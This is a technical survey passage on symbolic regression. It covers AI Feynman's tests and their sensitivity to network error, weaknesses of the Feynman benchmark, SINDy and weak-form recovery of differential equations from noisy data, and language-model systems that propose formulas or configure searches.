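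Even with correct values, a search can fail to recover an equation. Ibata and colleagues, whose full program recovered all 120 Feynman equations, also tested its search for factors alone, without the neural network and with exact function values and units. The search recovered 88 of the 115 equations with up to six variables. Most of the 27 it missed were deeply nested formulas with five or six variables, which its splitting rules could not take apart.

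### How network errors mislead the tests

If the network's estimates are typically off by 2% and the errors are independent, the four estimates in the separability test make its two sides differ by about 4%, even when the true law separates perfectly. The program therefore needs a tolerance, but any tolerance loose enough to accept the true law will also accept some laws that do not separate.

For example, suppose the simulator adds a constant background force of 0.005 to the running example. The law is now a product plus a constant, so in principle it fails the multiplicative test. But at the four points above, the two sides of the test are 0.2563 and 0.2607, and the network's own errors hide this 1.7% difference. AI Feynman would split the problem into two factors and then search for a product that does not exist. A tighter tolerance would instead make it reject a genuine split, and it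 would have to search for the whole formula at once.

A direct query at r = 100 can easily settle this case, because the background force there is larger than the attraction between small masses, and the two sides of the test differ by 71%. The network cannot supply that value if the table stops at r = 4. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *AI Feynman 2.0* that a network's accuracy can become quite poor where it has little data or has to extrapolate.

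The network's fit can also be poor where there is plenty of data. *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) fitted one network of 960 parameters to one Feynman equation, using three training algorithms from the same starting point. The mean squared error on held-out data was 3.38 with Adam, the most widely used of the three, 0.01 with L-BFGS, and 0.000002 with a variant of the Levenberg–Marquardt method. The difference came entirely from the training. Adam had the least running time, and the network was not AI Feynman's own, so the experiment doesn't measure how wrong AI Feynman's tests are. However, AI Feynman 2.0 also trains its network with Adam, and a user couldn't tell from the test results that the network had fitted badly.

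### What AI Feynman 2.0 added

The second version looks for a broader class of structure that Udrescu and colleagues call graph modularity. A formula is modular if some of its variables affect its value only through the single result of a smaller formula. The four symmetries in the 2020 version are special cases in which the smaller formula is a sum, difference, product or ratio. The second version can detect a smaller formula of any form by examining the network's gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each variable.

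In the running example, the slopes of the force with respect to the two masses are

(∂F/∂m1, ∂F/∂m2) = (k/r^1.5)·(m2, m1)

Changing r makes both slopes larger or smaller by the same factor, so the direction of this pair of numbers stays the same, which indicates that the variables enter the formula together as a group. The test doesn't require knowing how the masses combine, so the program starts the slow search for the combination only after finding that one exists. To save time, it checks only groups of up to three variables.

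Another test applies to functions of exactly two variables and looks for the form F[g(x) + h(y)], where F can be any function. It checks whether the ratio of the function's slopes in x and y is a product of a function of x and a function of y. In the running example, the ratio is −2r/(3p), where p is the product of the masses, so the example passes. Adding a constant background force does not change either slope, so this test also works on the law that the simple test failed on.

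The gradient tests find more structure, but they rely on the network's derivatives, which can be much less accurate than its values. Suppose the network's estimate of 1/r^1.5 is wrong by at most 0.001, in ripples that repeat every 0.5 units of distance. At r = 4, the value is off by less than 1%, but the slope can be off by 27% and the second derivative by five times its true value. The two-variable test is especially sensitive to such ripples because it uses derivatives of a ratio of slopes.

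Udrescu and colleagues also made the method more robust. The 2020 version accepted a formula or a split if its error was below a hand-set threshold. The new version keeps a Pareto front of candidates at each stage and measures both accuracy and complexity in bits. An exponent of 3/2 takes 3 bits, because it contains two small whole numbers, while a fitted decimal such as 1.49 takes about 31. The program rounds fitted constants to nearby whole numbers and fractions and adds the results as new candidates, so a law with the exponent 3/2 can beat a slightly more accurate one with 1.49.

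The new version also measures errors in bits, and doubling a large error adds only one bit. An outlier a thousand times as large as a typical error adds about 10 more bits than the typical error does, whereas squaring would give it a million times the weight. The brute-force search also became less sensitive to outliers. In the 2020 version, a single bad row could eliminate the right formula. The new search compares a formula's average error over the rows checked so far with that of the best earlier candidate, and rejects the formula only when the evidence against it is overwhelming.

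The bit count has its own bias because it depends on which operators the user allows. Udrescu and colleagues describe a case where the program had to recover a probability distribution from random samples, as it might with a simulator that returns random events. The true formula contained cos²θ, but the program ranked a formula with cos(cos θ) higher. After scaling and shifting, the two curves differ by at most about 0.02, and cos(cos θ) is shorter when the only operators are cosine and multiplication.

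More basically, AI Feynman 2.0 also could not split a function of one variable. Given a product of (β − 5) and a long expression in α, it correctly separated the two variables. But it then had to find the expression in α by brute force, which took too long because the expression combined a power, an exponential and several sines and cosines.

### The original results

Udrescu and Tegmark collected 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and 20 harder ones from other physics textbooks. The program they had to beat was Eureqa. The later paper compares all three programs, including on two new sets of problems:

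| Problems | Eureqa | AI Feynman, 2020 version | AI Feynman 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Feynman equations | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 harder equations | 15% | 85% | 90% |
| 12 new modular equations | 42% | 42% | 100% |
| 10 probability distributions | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Udrescu and Tegmark originally reported solving 90% of the harder equations, one equation more than the 85% in this comparison, so the first two rows are weak evidence that the second version solves more. The 12 modular equations are better evidence. Udrescu and colleagues chose them before testing any, but selected them to contain the kinds of structure that the new tests detect. One was the relativistic sum of four velocities. The program found that the formula depends on the first two velocities only through (v1 + v2)/(1 + v1·v2), in units where the speed of light is 1, and replaced them with that quantity. It then combined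 that quantity with the third velocity in the same way, and brute force solved the remaining equation.

The new version improved most in its tolerance of noise. Udrescu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the outputs and recorded the highest level, in powers of ten, at which each version could still find the formula. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the new version solved 73 of the 100 Feynman equations. The old version solved none at that level and 39 at 0.01.

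Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is severe if a formula's outputs are around 0.1, but hardly noticeable if they are around 100. In *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression*, Song, Cai and colleagues (2025) made the noise proportional to the spread of each formula's outputs. On the full set of 120 formulas, AI Feynman's recovery rate fell from 53.3% without noise to 0.8% with noise at a tenth of the spread. They also turned off dimensional analysis and gave every program about the same running time, which probably explains part of the gap between 53.3% and the original 100%.

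### Why the Feynman equations are now a weak test

The Feynman equations became the standard test for symbolic regression, but their data are unrealistic. Udrescu and Tegmark drew most inputs, including physical constants, at random from narrow ranges such as 1 to 5. Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, point out that even the speed of light varies between 1 and 5. Turning constants into variables also gives AI Feynman an advantage, since every constant becomes another variable to split off. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) observes that this puts more emphasis on AI Feynman's own simplification methods.

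Many of the problems are also very short, and some are the same problem under different names. For example, friction is a coefficient times a normal force, and the force on a charge is the charge times the electric field. In both problems the inputs range from 1 to 5, so a program receives the same kind of table and has to find x·y. Matsubara and colleagues count at least one such duplicate for about a quarter of the problems. *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022), a review of the field, makes the same complaint and adds that the data treat some whole-number quantities as continuous.

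Matsubara and colleagues rebuilt all 120 data sets with constants fixed at their real values and variables in physically sensible ranges. AI Feynman then solved 9 of the 30 easy problems, 1 of the 40 medium ones and 1 of the 50 hard ones. When they added one to three irrelevant columns to each table, it solved none. Those columns made the data harder to work with than most real data, because they could contain numbers as small as 10^−33 or as large as 10^33, which would make training a network difficult. But AI Feynman solved only 9% of the problems in the first test, which used ordinary physical quantities.

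Programs have since come close to solving the entire original set. On noise-free data, *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026) solved 74.1% of the problems under the rules of SRBench, a shared benchmark for symbolic regression programs. The best published rate had been AI Feynman's 55.8%. The program's formulas matched the test data to nine decimal places on 90.8% of the problems, but the scoring software failed to recognize some formulas with square roots or exact constants as equivalent to the true ones.

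Familiarity with the Feynman formulas is a more serious problem for methods that learn from large collections of formulas or text. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) studied a neural network trained in advance to write formulas from data. Of the Feynman formulas the network recovered, 82.6% had been in its training data. Short formulas are likely to appear in any large training set, even if nobody includes them deliberately.

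Language models have also been trained on physics textbooks. *LLM-SR* (2024) describes a prompt that asked a language model for the intensity produced by two interfering light sources and named the variables I1, I2 and delta. Without using any data, the model gave a first answer that contained the three terms of the textbook law, I1, I2 and √(I1·I2)·cos(delta), each with an adjustable coefficient. The paper also found that, given a description of each problem, the language model Mixtral assigned much higher probability to the Feynman equations than to newly invented ones.

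However, high scores on these equations are not always evidence of memory. In *LLM-ACES* (2026), a language model that saw only its previous best formula and that formula's error recovered 31 of the 120 equations (26%) exactly, and the paper takes this as a sign of recall. But PySR, which has no memory of physics, recovered 48.3% of the set in tests by Song and colleagues. A rate of 26% is therefore possible without recall, and you can't tell from the rate alone which equations the model remembered.

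The same uncertainty affects stronger results. Song and colleagues gave their language-model search the names and units of the variables. It recovered 82.5% of the equations without noise and 71.7% at the noise level where AI Feynman recovered 0.8%. They attribute these results to the model's ability to propose physically sensible formulas. An equally plausible explanation is that noise does little harm when the variable names are enough to identify a famous law.

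Rearranging the equations can make a language model rely less on memory. Shojaee and colleagues solved the Feynman equations for a different variable, so that an input became the output, and kept 111 problems no more complex than the originals. The best language-model method recovered 31.5% of them. They had made the set harder on purpose by removing any rearranged problem that a language model could answer without seeing the data.

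## Recovering differential equations from noisy trajectories

The methods so far need a table that contains the quantity the formula should produce. Many simulators instead return motion over time, such as the position of a pendulum every hundredth of a second. The hidden equation is then usually a differential equation, which gives the rate of change of the system's state. The output doesn't include that rate, so the user has to estimate it from noisy positions.

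Take a damped oscillator with two state variables:

dx/dt = −0.1x + 2y
dy/dt = −2x − 0.1y

A trajectory that starts at x = 2 and y = 0 circles the origin about once every 3.1 time units, and its amplitude shrinks by about 10% per time unit.

### Sparse regression over a candidate library

SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, is the best-known method for this task. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced it in *Discovering governing equations from data*. The user supplies a candidate library, the list of terms from which the method may build the equation. SINDy assumes that each rate of change is a weighted sum of a few of these terms:

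Ẋ = Θ(X)·Ξ

Here X holds the recorded states, with one row per time, and Ẋ holds their rates of change. Θ(X) has one column for each library term, and Ξ holds the unknown coefficients. With a library of terms up to degree two, three rows for the oscillator look like this:

| Time | 1 | x | y | x² | xy | y² | dx/dt | dy/dt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −4.00 |
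| 0.39 | 1 | 1.36 | −1.36 | 1.85 | −1.85 | 1.85 | −2.86 | −2.58 |
| 0.79 | 1 | 0 | −1.85 | 0 | 0 | 3.42 | −3.70 | 0.18 |

SINDy first fits all the coefficients by least squares. It sets every coefficient below a threshold λ to zero, refits the rest, and repeats until the set of terms stops changing. Brunton and colleagues tried this on the oscillator with 21 terms, up to degree five. They obtained

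dx/dt = −0.1015x + 2.0027y
dy/dt = −1.9990x − 0.0994y

and the other 19 coefficients in each equation were zero.

SINDy is much faster than evolving formulas because each fit requires only linear algebra. *Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos* (Kaptanoglu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports using about 0.001 core-hours per system. It estimates that an earlier study, mostly of genetic programming, used about 200 core-hours per system for each algorithm. But SINDy's library must contain each term complete except for its coefficient, so SINDy can find the k in k/r^1.5 but not the exponent 1.5.

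The result also depends on the threshold λ. Any λ above 0.1 would delete the damping term and leave an oscillator that never stops. The right λ depends on the units, since switching x from metres to millimetres divides the coefficient of x² in the equation for dx/dt by a thousand. Users therefore try many thresholds and compare the resulting models on held-out data. The open-source package *PySINDy* (2021) implements most variants of the method, and researchers also use it as a baseline for language-model agents.

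### How differentiation amplifies noise

Suppose the simulator reports the oscillator's state every h = 0.01 time units and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.01 to each value. That is only half a percent of the starting amplitude. The usual estimate of the rate of change is the central difference:

(x(t + h) − x(t − h)) / 2h

The noise in the two values combines to √2·σ, and dividing by 2h turns this into an error of about 0.7. The true rate never exceeds about 4. For a second derivative, the usual estimate is

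(x(t + h) − 2x(t) + x(t − h)) / h²

and its error is √6·σ/h², or about 245. The true second derivative never exceeds about 8.

Sampling more often makes each derivative estimate noisier, because the variance of a finite difference grows without limit as the time step shrinks (*Weak-Form Recovery of Stochastic Generators*, 2026). Increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the error from noise to 0.07, but the central difference then misses some of the curve between samples, which adds an error of up to about 0.03.

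SINDy's original tests avoided part of this problem. For the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection with three variables, Brunton and colleagues added noise to the derivatives and left the states clean, so every library column was exact. The recovered coefficients were within 0.03% of the true values. In another test, they added noise to the trajectories. SINDy still found the right terms, but the cubic coefficients were almost 8% off.

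### Smoothing and the weak form

The simplest remedy is to smooth the data before differentiating. A Savitzky–Golay filter, for example, fits a low-degree polynomial to a short moving window and uses the polynomial's slope as the derivative. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026) tested smoothing with SINDy and PySR in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*. It let both programs tolerate more noise, but they still failed at higher levels.

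The weak form avoids differentiating the data at all. Choose a time window from a to b and a smooth test function φ(t) that is zero at both ends. The product rule gives

d(φx)/dt = φ·(dx/dt) + x·(dφ/dt)

Integrating the left side over the window gives φ(b)x(b) − φ(a)x(a), which is zero. Therefore

∫ φ·(dx/dt) dt = −∫ x·(dφ/dt) dt

Now multiply the unknown equation, dx/dt = Σ ξⱼθⱼ(x), by φ and integrate it too:

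−∫ x·(dφ/dt) dt = Σ ξⱼ ∫ φ·θⱼ(x) dt

Here θⱼ are the library terms and ξⱼ their coefficients. The only derivative left is that of φ, which the user knows exactly. Each window supplies one row of the regression, and thresholding works as before.

With windows one time unit long and φ = 1 − 4s², where s is the time from the window's centre, the left side gives a weighted average of the oscillator's rate of change with an error of about 0.0035. The central difference has an error of 0.7, roughly 200 times larger.

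Kaptanoglu and colleagues compared the weak form with finite differences on 70 chaotic systems, using a library that contained every true term. The weak form gave clearly better coefficients at 1% noise. It also did better on clean data, where the gaps between samples still cause errors in finite differences.

The weak form depends on a good choice of test functions. Fung (2025), in *Overcoming error-in-variable problem in data-driven model discovery by orthogonal distance regression*, describes the weak form as a low-pass filter, which works well if the signal is sampled much faster than it changes. If the oscillator completed ten turns within each window, the integrals would be close to zero and the filter would remove the signal along with the noise. *Vitrify Exact Learning* also uses a weak form, with only three windows and high-degree polynomials. That suits values known to many digits,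 but the program usually returns no model when several variables are noisy.

Recovering partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary in space as well as time, is more sensitive to noise because these equations often contain second or higher derivatives. The weak form can move these derivatives onto the test function too. For diffusion, *Multi-Fidelity SINDy* (2026) shows how integration by parts moves both spatial derivatives off the data.

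Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *FoundPDE*. They simulated four diffusion–reaction equations from 20 starting states each and recorded 32 snapshots at 64 positions. The library had seven terms. FoundPDE is their own neural network, trained in advance to write an equation from such data. The table shows how many of the 80 trajectories gave exactly the right terms:

| Noise | Plain SINDy | Smoothed, 5-point window | Smoothed, 11-point window | Weak SINDy | FoundPDE |
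|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 27 | 9 | 53 | 68 |
| 1% | 0 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 54 |
| 2% | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 45 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 24 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Smoothing made recovery much worse on clean data, probably because its 11-point window covers a third of the 32 snapshots. The weak form helped, but it still lost two-thirds of its successes at 1% noise. When Liu and colleagues made its windows 50% wider, it recovered 6 trajectories at 1% noise instead of 17. Much of FoundPDE's lead comes from prior knowledge, since its training data covered 20 families of equations, including the four in this test.

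Better smoothing may allow strong-form methods to match weak-form ones. *PDE Identification Using Noise Adaptive Differentiation in Strong Form (S-IDENT)* (2026) adapts the smoothing to the noise in the data and reports results comparable to weak-form methods overall. In one test, a version of the method recovered the equation perfectly at up to 10% noise, while two weak-form programs failed at 1% and above. The weak-form programs ran with default settings, so better-chosen windows might have improved their results.

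Genetic programming sometimes outperforms sparse regression. *MDBench* (Ziaei Bideh, Georgievska and Gryak, 2025) compared 12 methods on 63 ordinary differential equations, which involve only time, and 14 partial ones. With little or no noise, genetic programming generally predicted the rates of change better for the ordinary equations. For the partial ones, weak SINDy, a sparse regression method, was significantly more accurate than PySR, which uses genetic programming. But on clean data both programs fully recovered the same six partial equations. No method fully recovered the other eight, which had more variables, more dimensions or forcing that varied across space.

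### Ensembles and fits to whole trajectories

An ensemble repeats the regression on random subsets of the data and checks how often each term survives. A term that appears in only a few fits probably comes from noise. Kaptanoglu and colleagues recommend ensembles, but they used them in every test, so their study doesn't measure the gain. On the clean partial differential equations in MDBench, weak SINDy recovered the same six equations with and without an ensemble, but the ensemble increased the average time from 4 minutes to 94. Resampling helps least on clean data, so this comparison mostly measures the added computing time.

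Even perfect derivatives would leave noise in the library. If the recorded x has noise of standard deviation σ, then x² is too large by σ² on average, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. Fung addresses this by estimating the clean trajectory and the equation together. Apart from a weak penalty on large coefficients, the quantity to minimise is

Σ(recorded state − estimated state)² / 2σₓ² + Σ(mismatch with the equation)² / 2σₘ²

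The first sum keeps the estimated trajectory close to the data, and the second keeps it close to a solution of the equation. σₓ is the size of the measurement noise, and σₘ is the size of the mismatch that the fit allows.

Some earlier programs allowed no mismatch between the estimated trajectory and the equations. This causes trouble in chaotic systems, where tiny errors grow exponentially. In one of Fung's examples, a fit with the right form of the Lorenz equations still drifted away from the data after about seven time units because of small numerical errors. When a small mismatch was allowed, the estimated trajectory could follow the data indefinitely.

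Fung's program, ODR-BINDy, reliably recovered the Lorenz equations at noise levels of up to 30% and outperformed an ensemble version of SINDy and two other whole-trajectory programs on all three systems tested. Fung did not fully tune the competitors, but gave one of them ten times as many samples and two of them an easier library for the Lorenz system. ODR-BINDy is slower, taking up to 90 seconds on a laptop for one Lorenz problem of 1,000 points.

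*Discovery of nonlinear dynamical systems using a Runge–Kutta inspired dictionary-based sparse regression* (Goyal and Benner, 2022) presents a method that takes less computation. It builds a standard numerical integration step into the regression, which removes the need to estimate derivatives.

### Missing terms and terms that look alike

These remedies all assume that the library contains the true terms. Suppose a simulator models a pendulum, whose equation contains sin θ, and the library has only powers of θ. For swings of up to one radian, θ − θ³/6 stays within 1% of sin θ, so SINDy can return a short equation that is accurate over that range but has the wrong form. At three radians, the polynomial gives −1.5, while sin θ is 0.14.

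Held-out data may not reveal that SINDy's library lacks the true terms. Gallo and colleagues removed every true term from the library and fitted five trajectories of a system moving around a small closed loop. On two of them, the resulting equations predicted held-out rates of change with an R² of 1.00.

*Ensemble-SINDy* recommends starting with low-order polynomials and enlarging the library until a sparse, accurate model appears. Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton (2020) developed *SINDy-PI*, which can recover equations with a variable in a denominator. *AutoSINDy* (2026) uses PySR to generate candidate terms from random subsets of the data, removes near-duplicates, and passes the rest to weak SINDy. It reports better predictions than SINDy achieves with a large ready-made library.

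Adding terms can also create a problem, because two terms can behave almost identically on the recorded trajectory. Without damping, the oscillator moves in a circle of radius R, where x² + y² always equals R². The terms x and x·(x² + y²) then differ only by a constant factor, so no regression on this trajectory can distinguish a linear equation from a cubic one.

Brunton and colleagues applied SINDy to a simulated flow past a cylinder. SINDy returned cubic terms when the data covered only the flow's final repeating pattern. When they added data from the flow settling into that pattern, SINDy found the quadratic terms that the theory of the flow predicts.

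The altered law in the running example has the same problem. On a circular orbit, r never changes, so every power of r fits equally well with a suitable constant. Gallo and colleagues point out that gravity and a linear spring are indistinguishable on such an orbit.

They measure the problem with the moment matrix

M = average of Φ(x)·Φ(x)ᵀ over the visited states

where Φ(x) is the list of library terms evaluated at state x. If two equations have coefficient lists that differ by d, the mean squared difference between their predicted rates of change is dᵀMd. A zero eigenvalue of M means that some change of coefficients has no effect on the visited states. A small one means that the change is hard to detect and needs more data or less noise. The user can compute the smallest eigenvalue before running any search.

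To test this, Gallo and colleagues kept one weather model's equations the same and varied the strength of its forcing, so that it settled to a point, went round a loop or became chaotic. They scored each result from 0 to 1 according to how many terms were right and how accurate the coefficients were. With a library of both true and wrong terms, SINDy scored at least 0.98 on large loops and chaotic motion, and 0.64 on a small loop. Giving it only the true terms made up for the limited information in the small loop and raised that score to 1. But when the system stayed at a fixed point, SINDy scored 0 even with only the true terms, and PySR scored 0.49.

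### Hidden variables and badly chosen coordinates

So far the simulator has reported every state variable. If it reports only x, dx/dt is no longer a function of the recorded data, because the oscillator passes through the same x in both directions. Eliminating y gives an equation in x alone:

d²x/dt² = −4.01x − 0.2·(dx/dt)

But this needs a second derivative, and the noise in x(t) also appears in the second difference, multiplied by −2/h². Over a run of 25 time units with the noise and step used above, least squares would give a coefficient of about −9 instead of −4.01. More runs would not reduce the bias, which is the same in each. The weak form helps because integrating by parts twice moves both derivatives onto the test function, provided that the function and its slope are both zero at the ends.

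Eliminating variables can also produce terms that the library lacks. Removing y and z from the Lorenz equations leaves an equation that divides by x, so a polynomial library no longer works. *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden variables among the field's main challenges and notes that different equations can produce indistinguishable trajectories over a limited time.

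Badly chosen coordinates can make a short equation long. In polar coordinates, the damped oscillator is dr/dt = −0.1r and dθ/dt = −2. If the simulator reported u = eˣ instead of x, the first equation would become du/dt = u·(2y − 0.1·ln u), which has no exact polynomial form. Each snapshot of the flow in the cylinder simulation contained 292,500 numbers, which Brunton and colleagues first reduced to three coordinates using earlier research on the flow. Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019) try to automate this step in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* by learning the coordinates and a sparse equation together.

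### The simulator's time step

In the earlier example of exponential decay, Euler's method with a step of 0.1 made the recovered rate 5% too high. The damped oscillator is far more sensitive to step size. With a step of 0.01, its amplitude decays at a rate of 0.08 instead of 0.1, and with a step of 0.05 it doesn't decay at all. At these step sizes, even a regression with accurate derivatives would get the programmed damping wrong by 20% or more.

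A cruder derivative, the forward difference (x(t + h) − x(t))/h, gives the intended equation here because it is exactly what Euler's method computes from the current state. If the user records every step without noise, regression on forward differences returns −0.1. Brunton and colleagues suggest that a version of SINDy that predicts the next state might recover a simulator's integration scheme in this way. But the user has to know or guess the scheme, and Fung notes that in practice the data and the fit rarely use the same one.

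If the user can change the simulator's time step, a simpler check is to halve it. Reducing the step from 0.01 to 0.005 moves the apparent damping from 0.08 to 0.09. The error is roughly proportional to the step, so extrapolating to a step of zero gives the programmed value of 0.1.

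## Language models that search a fixed table

A language model can use prior knowledge that PySR lacks, such as Newton's law of gravitation. That knowledge can be wrong for a particular simulator, as it is in the running example, so the program around the model has to detect the error and give the model a way to correct it.

Some programs ask the model to write formulas. Others ask it to advise or configure a conventional search, or to run the whole analysis.

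The first networks that wrote formulas learned from synthetic formulas instead of text. NeSymReS, from 2021, reads the rows of a table and writes skeletons, which are formulas with blanks for the constants. An optimiser then fills in the blanks. E2E, from 2022, writes the constants too, and an optimiser refines them. Neither network uses variable names or a description of the problem, and both do poorly on formulas unlike their training data. *LLM-SR* tested both on an oscillator with an invented force law and reports that, outside the range of the oscillator's training data, NeSymReS had an NMSE of 0.54 and E2E had one of 0.37. NeSymReS couldn't attempt a problem with four inputs.

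### LLM-SR: writing skeletons

LLM-SR asks a general language model to write each formula as a short Python function. The prompt describes the problem and its variables, and includes the scoring code and two functions from earlier in the search. The model returns four new functions with blanks for the constants. For the running example, one of them might be

F = c₀·m1·m2 / r²

An optimiser, usually BFGS, fits c₀ to the data. The best fit has about ten times the loss that noise alone produces. The optimiser can correct the exponent only if the model replaces the 2 with a blank. If the model's next attempt has r^c₁ in the denominator, the optimiser can find an exponent close to 1.5 immediately, whereas PySR may first need several mutations that make the fit worse.

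LLM-SR keeps its functions in several separate groups, much like PySR's populations. A new function enters a group only if it beats the group's best score, which is the negative mean squared error. To build the next prompt, the program picks a group at random and sorts its functions into clusters with equal scores. It then picks cluster i, with score sᵢ, with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

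The temperature τ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. With τ = 0.1, a cluster that scores −0.005 is only 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores −0.05, so weaker ideas still reach the model. Within a cluster, the program is more likely to pick shorter code.

The original tests used four problems, which the developers chose so that the model could not simply recite an answer. Two were oscillators with invented force laws, and one was a bacterial growth law with invented terms for temperature and acidity. The fourth was a set of real measurements of how aluminium stretches under stress. This table gives the NMSE outside the range of the training data:

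| Method | Oscillator 1 | Oscillator 2 | Bacterial growth | Stress–strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 0.31 | 0.0098 | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| LLM-SR with Mixtral | 0.0002 | 0.029 | 0.0037 | 0.095 |
| LLM-SR with GPT-3.5 | 0.0005 | 0.00004 | 0.026 | 0.052 |

LLM-SR generated about 10,000 skeletons per problem, while PySR ran for more than two million iterations. On the bacterial growth problem, PySR fitted the training range well, with an NMSE of 0.038, but outside that range it did no better than predicting the mean. With Mixtral, LLM-SR did worse than PySR on the second oscillator, although the paper reports that LLM-SR consistently beat the other methods.

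The developers then removed parts of LLM-SR and ran it again on the second oscillator with GPT-3.5. The full program had an NMSE of 0.0000002 within the training range. The error rose to 0.10 without repeated refinement, and to 0.38 when the model had to write the constants itself. Removing the description of the problem also made the results much worse. So the model's prior knowledge helped on this problem, but it was of little use without numerical fitting and feedback.

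### Advising an evolutionary search

LaSR, which Grayeli and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies mainly on an evolutionary search like PySR's. A language model reads formulas from the search and writes short statements about them, called concepts, such as "the output falls as a power of distance". LaSR stores these concepts in a library. For a small share of the mutations and crossovers, the language model writes the new formula, using some of the concepts as guidance. The evolutionary search still selects which formulas survive, based on error and complexity.

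LaSR did worse than PySR in *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested both on 129 problems that combine known scientific terms with invented ones, taken from the benchmark by Shojaee and colleagues. A problem counted as solved if a formula predicted the test points to within 1%, after the worst 5% of the points were discarded. PySR solved 33% of the problems, and LaSR solved between 9% and 16%, depending on the language model. However, PySR ran for 7.5 times as many evolution cycles and could use longer formulas, so the result is weak evidence about whether LaSR's concepts help.

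IdeaSearchFitter, which Song, Cai and colleagues used to recover 82.5% of the Feynman equations, also puts a language model inside an evolutionary search. The model writes new formulas with a plain-language rationale, which is meant to steer the search towards formulas that make physical sense.

### KeplerAgent: configuring PySR and PySINDy

*Think like a Scientist* (Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2026) has a language model use PySR and PySINDy as a human user would. At each step, a program called KeplerAgent gives the model the task, a list of tools, a list of the files produced so far and a log of earlier tool calls. The model replies with one tool call and its settings, and KeplerAgent runs the tool and adds the result to the log.

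The model usually begins by writing Python code to summarise or plot the data, and it can use a second model to describe a plot. For differential equations it can also call a symmetry finder, which trains a small network to predict the rates of change, then looks for transformations, such as rotations, that leave the predicted dynamics unchanged. PySINDy can then restrict its library to equations with the same symmetry. When the model calls PySR instead, it can supply a template. In the running example, the template f(m1, m2)·g(r) would make PySR search for two short formulas instead of one long one. AI Feynman tries to detect the same split with a neural network.

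The loop ends when a formula's average error falls below 0.1% or the model runs out of tool calls. Yang and colleagues measured this error on the test data, which a user with a new problem would not have.

On the 111 rearranged Feynman equations, one run of KeplerAgent recovered 39, PySR alone recovered 42 and LLM-SR recovered 35. The best of three KeplerAgent runs recovered 47, but that run was again chosen by test error. KeplerAgent had a clearer advantage in time, taking about four minutes per problem while PySR took 41, because Yang and colleagues gave PySR a long run with many operators. A long enough search therefore made up for the missing knowledge on these problems.

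KeplerAgent did much better on ten systems of differential equations, with two equations each:

| Method | Recovered from clean data | Recovered from noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| LLM-SR | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| KeplerAgent | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

But Yang and colleagues did not test PySINDy or the symmetry finder without the language model. Sparse regression is well suited to such systems, so the advantage may come mostly from the tools. A fixed script that called the symmetry finder and then PySINDy would have been a better comparison.

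### SR-Scientist: analysing the data over many steps

*SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) gives the model more freedom. The model has one tool that runs any analysis code it writes and another that fits and scores a skeleton. It starts with a target error. Most of the models tested cannot read images, so the model might compute statistics instead of plotting the data, then propose a formula, examine where the formula's errors are largest, and revise it. It can take up to 25 turns. The program then starts a new conversation that includes the best few formulas so far, and tightens the target if the model reached it. After up to 40 rounds, the program submits the formula with the lowest error on the observed data.

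On the same 129 problems with invented terms, SR-Scientist solved between 32% and 64%, depending on which of five language models it used. LLM-SR solved between 25% and 41% with those models, and PySR solved 29%. Xia and colleagues limited PySR to 100,000 candidate formulas, far fewer than a default run tries. This limit probably lowered its score only slightly, since PySR solved 33% in the longer runs by Li and colleagues.

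Xia and colleagues also trained one of the models on the task by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. The reward depends on s, the average percentage error of the best formula the model finds:

R = (log s_max − log s) / (log s_max − log s_goal), limited to the range 0 to 1

If s_max is 100% and the goal is 0.1%, an error of 10% gives a third of the full reward and an error of 1% gives two-thirds. The reward therefore rises with improvements well before the model finds an accurate formula. Training raised the share of problems solved from 32% to 41%.

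These successes needed a lot of search. Li and colleagues recorded how LLM-SR and SR-Scientist improved as they made more calls to a language model. LLM-SR had solved 2% of the problems after 20 calls and 34% after 1,000. SR-Scientist rose from 9% after an average of 12 calls to 47% after 370. If the models had remembered the answers, most of the successes would have come in the first few calls.

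### Comparing the roles

These programs differ in many ways besides the model's job, so their scores don't show which job suits a language model best. Xie and colleagues tried to separate the two in July 2026 by building variants of one program, LLM-PySR, all using GPT-5.1. Their preferred role for the model is search controller. Each round has five steps:

1. The model receives a description of the problem, the meanings of the variables, up to 100 rows of data and notes from earlier rounds.
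2. It returns a search plan, which sets the allowed operators, a maximum depth for the formulas, and up to five input variables. These can include new ones built from the columns, such as m1·m2.
3. Fixed rules check the plan, and PySR searches within it.
4. The model reviews the formulas that PySR returns, but numerical rules decide which of them count as successes.
5. The model condenses the results into notes for the next round.

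After at most ten rounds, the program simplifies the best formula wherever this barely affects its accuracy.

A good plan can make the search much smaller. If the model supplies p = m1·m2 as a single variable in the running example, the law becomes c·p/r^1.5, and the number of expressions the same size as the law falls from 3.7 million to about 26,000. But if the plan assumes r² and leaves out the power operator, PySR cannot find the law.

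Xie and colleagues describe this tradeoff with an upper bound on how much worse the returned formula is than the best possible one:

excess error ≲ pruning bias + estimation error + search error

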